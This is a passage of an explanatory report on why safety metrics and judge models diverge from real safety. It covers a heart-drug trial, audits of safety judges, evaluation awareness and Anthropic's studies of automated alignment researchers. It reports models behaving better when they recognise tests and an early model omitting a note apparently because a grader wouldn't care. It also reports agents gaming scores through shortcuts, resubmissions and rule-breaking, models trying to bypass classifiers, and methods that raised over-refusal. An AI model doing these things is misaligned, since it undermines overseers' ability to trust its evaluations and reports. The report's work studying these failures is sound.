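Limiting the optimization may not avoid the problem. One way to limit it is to penalize a model for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could give ordinary answers nearly all the time and, very rarely, an answer with an enormous undeserved score. Its average score would be high and its KL distance almost zero, although its answers would be no better than before.

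A scoring model's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reliably predict how well it will stand up to optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test of writing quality than those that answered at once. When the researchers trained language models against them, the advantage usually reversed. Some partly trained reward models also produced better results than the finished ones. In a sweep, a judge's error rate on typical candidates may therefore be a poor guide to its errors on the winner.

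### When a better score means less safety

Selection can also make a model less safe than it was before. As explained earlier, this requires a strong enough negative correlation between *T* and *B*. If ρ is that correlation and the noise is independent of both, the covariance of *T* and *D* is

τ² + ρτβ,

which is negative when ρ is below −τ/β. Since a correlation cannot be lower than −1, this is possible only if the divergence varies more than the true improvement does.

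Take τ = 1, β = 2 and *s* = 1, with a correlation of −0.6, which is below the limit of −0.5. The covariance is 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. The variance of the scores is 1 + 4 − 2.4 + 1, or 3.6. On average, *T* therefore equals −0.2/3.6 of the winner's score, *B* equals 2.8/3.6 of it and *e* equals 1/3.6:

| Candidates | Winner's score | *T* | *B* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.92 | −0.16 | 2.27 | 0.81 |
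| 100 | 4.76 | −0.26 | 3.70 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 6.15 | −0.34 | 4.78 | 1.71 |

The average candidate leaves safety unchanged, but the winner of 1,000 makes the model 0.34 points less safe on average, and about 63% of such winners reduce safety, so a developer would do better to choose at random. The developer could not detect this harm from the scores, because on average the winner exceeds the Bonferroni threshold of 3.89 by an even wider margin than in the independent case, and a retest would still show a gain of about 4.4 points.

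Only data can show how often real metrics behave like this. Researchers who study online experiments often worry about click-bait. A misleading headline raises clicks and lowers sales, even though clicks look like a good stand-in for sales when customers who click more also buy more. Provenzano found a more encouraging pattern at Zalando, where the metrics most closely related to the company's long-term measure among individual customers also tended to move with it when the company changed something. His data come from one retailer, whose employees were not searching for ways to exploit those metrics.

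Training against a score gives a clearer example of harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal reasoning with a proxy reward. Early in training, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a small set of held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. The researchers could detect the fall in accuracy because the questions had known answers.

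### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In a famous medical case, treatments that improved a metric caused deaths. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, which makes extra beats more likely. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood effectively. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to prevent sudden deaths.

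The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out whether they did. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a review of one of the drugs, the patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats were suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked or to a placebo. The metric had therefore already improved in every patient who entered the main comparison.

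An interim analysis in 1989 found more deaths on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than on placebo, and the investigators stopped giving them. The trial's final report, published in 1991, counted 63 deaths among the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) and 26 among the 743 on placebo (3.5%). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report with a literature review, recounts that the trial continued with a third drug, ethmozine, and that this part also ended early because mortality was higher in the treated group.

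The metric effect was positive and the true improvement was negative, so the divergence was larger than the whole metric effect. The investigators discovered the harm because they counted deaths. Recording more heartbeats would have made them more certain of the suppression without revealing its relation to mortality.

CAST tested too few drugs to show whether those that suppress extra beats most also kill most often, so its data cannot be used to estimate ρ. Its result also may not apply to every heart patient. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* notes that only 19% of participants had undergone a procedure to open a blocked artery and another 19% had undergone bypass surgery, and argues that doctors have since extended the warning to kinds of heart disease the trial did not study.

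A much smaller trial shows how easily researchers can miss such a result. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, an article on the reporting of clinical trials, describes a trial in which 48 patients with suspected heart attacks received the drug lorcainide and 47 received a placebo. Among the patients researchers could still record six weeks later, 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo had severe arrhythmias. By then, 9 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 on placebo. Some of the apparent benefit may have arisen because the sickest lorcainide patients died and could not be recorded. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent" and added that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

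## How safety metrics have been found to diverge from safety

Judge models can agree well with people on the kind of test that developers use to validate them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 responses from a public collection, half of which a majority of three human raters had called harmful. WildGuard matched the human verdict on 93%, LLaMA Guard 3 on 92%, a classifier from the HarmBench project on 83%, and ShieldGemma on 70%. A developer could rank candidates fairly well with WildGuard or LLaMA Guard 3 if the judge's mistakes fell equally on every candidate. But the judges' mistakes changed when researchers changed the source or style of the responses.

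### An audit of four judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit from March 2026, retested LLaMA Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, along with two other judges, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five standard methods of testing whether a model will comply. People graded 6,642 of the responses on the five-point scale described earlier. The researchers graded 2,370 themselves, and hired labellers who had passed a short quiz graded the rest. The researchers checked 90 labelling assignments and found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

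The researchers measured accuracy on a sample of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the judges' results were close to 50%. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Moving the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" would not have helped much. When JailJudge scored responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a random harmful response scored higher than a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the method.

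The errors depended on the combination of model and method. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27-B. When a judge's accuracy varies this much between models, a developer comparing a candidate model with the current one has little reason to expect the judge's errors to cancel.

These errors changed which method looked best. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision for that method, the share of flagged responses that people also called harmful. Suppose one method has a reported success rate of 90%, but only 20% of the flagged responses are harmful. Its corrected rate is 18%. A second method with a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 60% has a corrected rate of 30%, so it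 ranks higher after the correction.

Methods that search step by step gave a less clear result. As the searches progressed, neither the judges' scores nor human ratings of the responses' harmfulness rose consistently.

Scoring more requests with the same judge would have made the wrong ranking more precise. Collecting more flagged responses per request does help with the narrower question of whether the model ever gave a harmful answer to that request. If 20% of flagged responses are harmful and the errors are independent, ten flagged responses will include at least one harmful one 89% of the time. But if the judge misreads every answer to a request for the same reason, the extra responses do not help.

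### The limits of the audit

People graded only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, because most of the others were refusals or irrelevant text and labelling them would have used up the budget. This filter makes the four judges look worse than they would on ordinary responses. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would call every labelled response harmful, so it would be right on half of a balanced sample even if it were 95% accurate on everything the models wrote. This helps explain why the HarmBench classifier scored 83% in the earlier test but 45% to 58% here. The audit is a fair test of judges that grade the results of a search for flagged responses, but it understates the accuracy of a judge that grades a random sample of a candidate's answers.

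Because nobody graded the answers that StrongREJECT passed, the filter also hides cases where the judge passed a harmful answer, which is the error that matters most in a safety sweep. The corrected success rates leave out the answers it passed too, so a method would rank too low if StrongREJECT tends to miss its harmful answers. The audit also did not include models with special defensive training, although a safety sweep would compare such models.

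Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. The introduction gives 6,442 labelled responses, but the abstract gives 6,642, which is the sum of the two batches. The introduction also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper reports that the number of responses falls as the grade rises from harmless to harmful. If so, only about a fifth of the labelled responses that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmful.

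The human grades are also a proxy for harm, because the graders counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work.

### Judges that are wrong together

A developer without human labels might use several judges and trust the verdicts on which they agree. The audit tested this idea by measuring agreement among its four judges. If a share *p* of the judges call a response harmful, the agreement score is

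1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The agreement score is 1 when the judges are unanimous, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average agreement score was close to 1, yet the judges consistently disagreed with the human labels. Averaging the judges' own scores helped little, and for Llama-3.1-8B the average had no clear correlation with the human grades.

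The researchers also checked how accurate each judge was on responses that all the other judges had misjudged. If the judges made their mistakes independently, each would do as well on these responses as on any others. Three of the judges had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%, but were right on only 17% to 30% of these responses.

Some of this overlap comes from the filter, since StrongREJECT had already scored every harmless response in the sample as harmful. But a developer creates a similar sample by selecting candidates with one judge and confirming them with a second, which may share the first one's weaknesses.

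Developers' own assessments may have this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated audit with about 3,200 simulated investigations of each model. Other Claude models ran the investigations, and Claude Mythos 5 graded the results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong criticizing an earlier assessment, argues that agreement between evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions. This concern is plausible, but the post does not test it with measurements.

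### Changes of style

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's comparison of an answer with the same answer plus an apology is somewhat artificial, because developers seldom compare two nearly identical answers. In a more realistic test, they had a judge compare answers from two different models on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation, and calculated how often each model won. They then added an apology to all of one model's answers and repeated the comparison. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apology raised that model's win rate by 15 points on average, while rerunning the judge on the same answers changed win rates by 0.5 points. A developer who used reruns to estimate the possible error would therefore have missed an effect 30 times as large.

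Five of the eleven judges shifted by at least 10 points towards the apologetic model, while one, Command R, shifted 8 points away from it. In a sweep, this error would affect only the candidates that apologise more.

In another bias, Claude 3 Haiku favoured whichever answer came second, which moved win rates by up to 29 points. Candidates would usually share this effect, since each gets a similar advantage if the developer always shows its answer second. Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts largely cancels the bias. Length mattered much less, since rewriting answers to be longer with the same meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points.

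Agreement with people did not predict which judges would resist these effects. The judges agreed with the majority of three human raters on 62% to 71% of pairs, and on fewer than 60% of self-harm pairs. Larger models usually agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they were not consistently better at ignoring irrelevant features. A validation study that reports only agreement rates can therefore miss a judge's strong preference for apologies.

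Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 responses as bulleted lists, news reports or stories, then collected new human labels. These matched the original labels on at least 99% of responses, so the rewriting barely changed how harmful people found the answers. Bulleted lists made all four judges slightly more accurate, but stories made three of them miss more harmful responses.

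Suppose a candidate makes a model answer in stories, while 20% of its answers remain harmful. If the judges' error rates in that experiment also apply here, the apparent improvement depends on which judge the developer uses:

| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original → story | Harmless answers flagged, original → story | Apparent improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 11.2 |
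| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 8.8 |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 6.8 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | −5.2 |

The true improvement is zero in every row, so the last column shows only divergence. With the HarmBench classifier, about 500 prompts per model would give the candidate a 50% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests. Scoring the same answers with LLaMA Guard 3 would have given the developer a warning.

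The error rates are rough because they come from 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. Each response accounts for 2 percentage points, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Eiras and colleagues left out error bars because they had set the judges to give repeatable answers, but a different set of 100 responses could still have given different rates.

### Evaluation awareness

Even a perfect judge gives misleading results if a model behaves better in tests than in deployment. This can happen when a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose the current model sometimes recognises a test and answers more carefully, so it gives harmful answers to 6% of test prompts but 10% of requests in deployment. A candidate replacement recognises tests more often and gives harmful answers to only 3% of test prompts, but still to 10% of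 requests in deployment. The metric improves by 3 percentage points even though the candidate is no safer in deployment.

Recent models can often tell tests from real use when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, showed models real deployment data paired with a synthetic copy. Opus 5 identified which was which 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for the older Opus 4.7. Yet Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of the Institute's main trials, so a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

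A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. In another set of trials, the Institute started each model partway through a task in which it had apparently begun to undermine safety research. Opus 5 actively continued in 2 of 1,482 trials, or 0.1%, while Mythos 5 did so in 13.6%. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large gap. But the Institute says it cannot be confident that Opus 5 would behave as well in deployment, because the model may have recognised the test and acted accordingly. Mythos 5 could recognise tests nearly as well, so awareness could explain the gap only if it affected Opus 5's behaviour more strongly.

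To test whether awareness of being evaluated causes better behaviour, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) changed that awareness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. The pattern came from the difference between test and deployment contexts. Steering made the model worse at telling the two apart, and the success rate of attempts to make it comply with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench rose by 7.5 percentage points. With a random pattern, the rate fell by 2.5 points.

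The same paper found an absolute correlation of 0.77 between awareness and safety results across models, after adjusting for model size. This is weaker evidence of causation, since some other feature of the models' training could influence both.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a similar experiment on that model. Suppressing the internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic concludes that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than its tests suggest. Another explanation it gives is that the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, and may do the same in deployment. Suppressing evaluation awareness would then weaken a real safeguard, and the experiment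 would overstate the gap between tests and deployment. The same objection applies to the Llama result.

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions evaluation significantly more often than its predecessors, but that its awareness of being evaluated has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Measures of awareness can also conflict. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than recent models on one measure and less often on another.

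A model can also represent a grader internally without mentioning one. In an expense-auditing task, an early version of Opus 5 noticed that one receipt had triggered overlapping rules, and wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. Its final answer counted the receipt twice without a note. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. One description read "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. This suggests, but does not show, that the idea of a grader caused the omission.

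Candidates in a sweep probably share some of their evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of it in the internal activity of all six open models it examined. In the Olmo models, which researchers can examine at each stage of training, awareness was present in the base model, grew during fine-tuning on example answers and then stayed stable, but the effects of steering grew at every stage. If a sweep's candidates and the current model all start from the same base, any influence of this awareness that they share will largely cancel when the developer compares them. But each candidate is a change in training, and training can also change how much awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increases during training and is lower in deployment.

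Adding test prompts will not expose this error if the models recognise those prompts too, so a developer also needs evidence from deployment. Anthropic's automated audit rated Opus 5 as better aligned than Mythos 5 on nearly all its core measures. But when Anthropic monitored internal use, it found that the two models tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, at similar rates. For Opus 5, the rate was below 0.01% of monitored completions. Both results could be accurate, because the monitoring counted only a few kinds of behaviour, while the audit creates situations that rarely come up in ordinary work.

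## Two studies of automated alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents ran sweeps of alignment methods on their own. The researchers scored every method, let the agents try to raise that score, and then ran some of the highest-scoring methods on other tests. The results sometimes show whether a gain came from luck, a quirk of the scoring, or a method that worked.

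### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). People may face a similar problem when they supervise models more capable than themselves. The weak model, or teacher, was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model, or student, had 4 billion. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot answers and predicts which one people preferred. The teacher labels many such pairs, some of them wrongly, and the student has to learn from those labels.

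The score is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (*A*(method) − *A*(teacher)) / (*A*(ceiling) − *A*(teacher)).

Each *A* is an accuracy on test data. *A*(method) is the student's accuracy under the method being tested, and *A*(ceiling) is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of pairs right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A method that leaves the student worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

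Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, shared findings on a forum, and could send predictions to a scoring server without limit. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas, but still reached almost three times the human score.

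### Lucky seeds and dataset shortcuts

Because agents could score as many models as they liked, they could easily raise their scores through luck. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the copy with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. That is 0.05 on the PGR scale, since the whole gap in the example above is 20 points. The best of 20 seeds would then score about 0.09 above the average seed by chance alone.

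Agents also found shortcuts in the data. In a mathematics task, the student model had to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the student rely on that answer and ignore the teacher. In a coding task, agents worked out which programs came from the same language model, and which of these groups contained more correct programs. Wen and colleagues wanted to measure how well a strong model can learn from a weak one. A method that doesn't use the teacher makes no true improvement on that, so all of its gain is divergence.

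Testing on different data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on that data, and these shortcuts kept working. Wen and colleagues had set aside mathematics problems from another source and harder coding problems, and the methods that exploited patterns in the data scored well on those too, probably because the solutions to the new problems had been collected in much the same way.

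The researchers had tried to remove exploitable patterns beforehand, but they say none of the team predicted what the agents would find. They therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which had proved harder to exploit, and kept mathematics and code for later tests. Some agents also broke the experiment's rules in other ways, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

A correction for multiple testing would have dealt with the lucky seeds, provided that it counted every seed and every submission, including the abandoned ones. It would hardly have affected the main result. If each score has noise of 0.05, the difference between two scores has noise of about 0.07, and the Bonferroni threshold for a million tests is a difference of about 0.38. The agents led the human baseline by 0.74. (This calculation leaves out overfitting to the test pairs, which the agents used over and over.)

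The same correction would have passed the shortcuts, which raise accuracy on any large sample from these datasets.

### Transfer to other tasks and to production

The researchers then applied two of the methods from the chat task to mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics. Its PGR on code was 0.47, still about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

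The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method does more than exploit quirks of the chat data, because those quirks are unlikely to help a model check mathematics. The drop to 0.47 suggests that part of the gain depends on the task.

A trial on Anthropic's own training system was less successful. The team used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 to predict which answers people find helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but the full report lists its PGR as 0.78 and another method's as 0.93. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that produced the 0.97 result.

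One inconclusive trial of one method does not support the headline of The Decoder's news report *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, which says the results vanished in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, because they tried only a very simple way of asking it which answer was better. But they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular datasets and models they were developed on. For a company that wants methods for its own models, any gain that depends on such features is divergence, and no correction of the original scores could have predicted how much of that gain would be lost.

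### Ten alignment failures

The second study, from August, used safety metrics as the target. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to fix it in a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and saw the resulting score before proposing another method. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total.

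Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

On each benchmark, a method closes some share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1. The method's overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80%, 40% and 10% of the three gaps scores 32%, compared with 43% for an ordinary average. A method that closes 90% of two gaps and none of the third scores zero.

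This rule makes it harder to win by exploiting one benchmark. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only 26%, so it must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third. The rule does not protect against a flaw that all the benchmarks share.

The agents never saw the test questions. Each failure also had a hidden benchmark, which tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a new setting and whose content the agents knew nothing about. For deception, the agents optimised scores on three sets of questions from a benchmark called MASK, and the hidden benchmark was DeceptionBench, which gives the model different incentives to deceive.

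The last test was Petri, an open-source tool for auditing a model's behaviour in conversation. An auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one or more turns. A judge model then reads the conversation and rates the worst behaviour in it from 1 to 10, where 10 is the least safe. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. For each failure, they audited the leading method that had the best result on the hidden benchmark. They did not use Petri to select any method in these main experiments.

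### Gains on tests the agents had not optimised

For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect on that benchmark and each result were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 1,000 studies. The selected methods also did better than the untrained model in almost every Petri comparison, whether the conversations lasted one, three or five turns. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

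Some of the changes were large. In three-turn audits for prompt injection, the average rating fell from 8.7 for the untrained model to 2.1 for the winner. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to about 5.7.

This is strong evidence that the methods did more than exploit the benchmarks. If the gains came only from a gap between the metrics and safety, a method would have to exploit several benchmarks at once, a hidden benchmark, and an auditor that makes up its own scenarios, and the agents would have had to find such a method for nearly every failure. A real change in the models' behaviour is a much simpler explanation.

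The tests were not fully independent of one another, though. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden test was a separate part of a benchmark that the agents had optimised, so a flaw in that benchmark's scoring could affect both parts. The Petri judge came from the same family of models as the agents, and the audits targeted the same ten failures.

Higher scores also stopped predicting better audits near the top. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking:

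| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle. A winning score contains more luck and divergence than a middling one, which could explain some of the flattening above the middle. But the margins of error for deception are about 0.6 points, and Chen and colleagues offer other explanations. For example, the small models may already have been about as safe as half an hour of training could make them.

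False discovery control would have been useful at the bottom of this ranking. The lowest-ranked deception method scored slightly above zero on the benchmarks but made the model significantly worse in the audit. A score that close to zero would probably have failed a corrected test.

Petri ratings are weaker evidence when agents optimise them directly. In another experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours, using Petri ratings as the score. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, and Anthropic describes this result as nearly matching its production models. But the 65% is the best of all these attempts, measured by the same audit the agent was optimising for. Chen and colleagues caution that the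 result covers only the ten failures and does not apply directly to alignment as a whole.

### Optimising one benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether several benchmarks were necessary by running a team of agents on prompt injection with only one. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9%.

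They repeated the test on jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a harmful request so that a model will comply. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark and together trained and scored 453 methods. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's best method on three benchmarks the team had not seen, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

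No multiple-testing procedure would have flagged the prompt-injection winner. Suppose the benchmark had 200 questions, about the average in this study, and the untrained model scored 50%. Closing 70.9% of the gap would raise the score to about 85%, a gain of roughly eight standard deviations, while the Bonferroni threshold for 150 tests is only 3.4 standard deviations. A developer with only that benchmark would have had a statistically significant result even after correction, although the model was no better at resisting other injections.

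This experiment comes close to isolating the divergence, because the researchers changed the benchmark and kept the trained model the same. It also shows that the main results depended on the choice of benchmarks. Chen and colleagues advise using as many benchmarks as possible, since it is hard to predict which ones will lead to general improvements.

### The best of 150 scores

Each winning score in the main experiments was the highest of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. As a rough estimate, if a method really closes 80% of the gap on each of three benchmarks, with 200 questions each and a baseline of 50%, chance in the choice of questions gives its overall score a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 6.5 points too high on average. The bias would normally be smaller, because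 most methods are worse than the leaders and have little chance of winning.

For deception, the winner closed 82% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. A bias of 6 points is too small to explain that difference, but it matters more when comparing the winner with the best human proposal, which came much closer. Each researcher also had only one attempt, with up to eight hours to write the proposal, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

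A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 runs for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. With the noise in the example above, keeping the best of five submissions would add almost 3 points. In the other 13, the agents tried to get around the study's rules in various ways. One resubmission reached the top three for its failure, but none of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor could have missed some cases, although Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them.

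Statistical corrections can solve a problem like resubmission. The researchers could have counted each resubmission as another test, averaged the repeated scores, or rescored the finalists once on new questions. Any of these would have removed the advantage of resubmitting, and the ten main findings would probably still have held.

### Checks for side effects

Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. They gave each trained model 300 questions on academic subjects, 200 arithmetic problems and 200 instruction-following tests. A method failed if the 95% confidence interval for any of its three results lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

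With so few questions, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The true probability is somewhat higher because some of the runs were compared with the same untrained model. So the methods probably made the models worse at following instructions. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the full report says only that the check rules out a collapse.

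Correcting this check for multiple testing would have made it weaker. Its null hypothesis is that a method does no damage, and a correction requires stronger evidence to reject that hypothesis, so more of the damaging methods would have passed. A developer who wants protection from side effects should reverse the null hypothesis and accept a method only if the data rule out a loss larger than, say, 3 points. That would take many more questions.

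The most common side effect was refusing harmless requests. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving ten kinds of behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, again scored by Petri. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. The highest-scoring method reached 48 but failed this check, and the best method that passed scored 22. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed on refusals. Refusing more often can raise many safety scores at once, so averaging ten of them does little to reveal the extra refusals.

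Whether such a gain is divergence depends on what the developer means by safety. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model could score well on a test that counts refusals while failing to direct anyone to help.

The accepted winner barely passed the refusal check, with the lower end of its confidence interval exactly at the limit. It was the best of hundreds of submissions, so it may have passed partly by luck. Retesting its refusals on new conversations would show whether it had.

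### Claims and criticism

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the August report, argued that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a fix works. It was responding to Bowkis and colleagues' warning that optimisation will concentrate an agent's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. The August report drops "Reliably" from the title and says benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a fix works.

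The later wording is more accurate. A benchmark applies the same rule to every method, which removes one source of human error, but people still chose the questions and the rule. The agents that optimised a single benchmark made the kind of mistake that Bowkis and colleagues describe, since their methods looked successful to anyone who checked only that score. The researchers caught the mistake because they could compare results on other benchmarks.

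Chen and colleagues state that their benchmarks and audits are "only proxies for deployment misalignment". They did not test whether the gains last after extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, which leaves agents nothing to optimise. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, an article in a German trade magazine, similarly argues that better results in ten defined test areas do not prove that a system is robust outside them.

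No outside group appears to have published a replication of either study by early October 2026, although the code for both is public.

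## What can correct systematic divergence

Nothing in the scores that the prompt-injection agents optimised showed that their winner would fail on other benchmarks. Correcting divergence requires that kind of information, which has to come from outside the metric. In the two-worlds argument, the divergence *B* could take any value. Each remedy restricts *B* with an assumption that may be wrong.

Retesting a candidate on fresh prompts removes only the noise *e*, because the same judge makes the same mistakes on the new answers.

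### Human labels

The most direct remedy is to have people read some of the answers. A developer could rely on their labels alone, but labels are expensive and a judge model's verdicts are cheap. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small number of labels with a large number of verdicts. Count a verdict or label as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the judge grades *N* answers from a model, and both the judge and a person grade *n* others, the estimate of the model's harmful share is

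(mean verdict on the *N* answers) + (mean of label minus verdict on the *n* answers).

The judge's average error on this model distorts the first term, and the second term estimates that error and cancels it. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the judge is. A bad judge only makes it noisier, because its variance is

σ²(gap)/*n* + σ²(verdict)/*N*,

where the gap is the label minus the verdict. Verdicts are cheap enough to make the second term small, so the number of labels usually determines the precision.

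According to a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the variance of the gap is the share of answers on which judge and label disagree, minus the square of the average gap. If they disagree on 16% of answers, equally often in each direction, the gap has a standard deviation of √0.16, or 0.4. A sweep compares two models, each with its own correction, so the standard error of the combined correction is √(2 × 0.4²/*n*). To bring that down to 1 percentage point, the developer needs

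*n* = 2 × 0.16/0.01² = 3,200 labels per model.

Applied to the apologetic candidate, the method would typically give these results:

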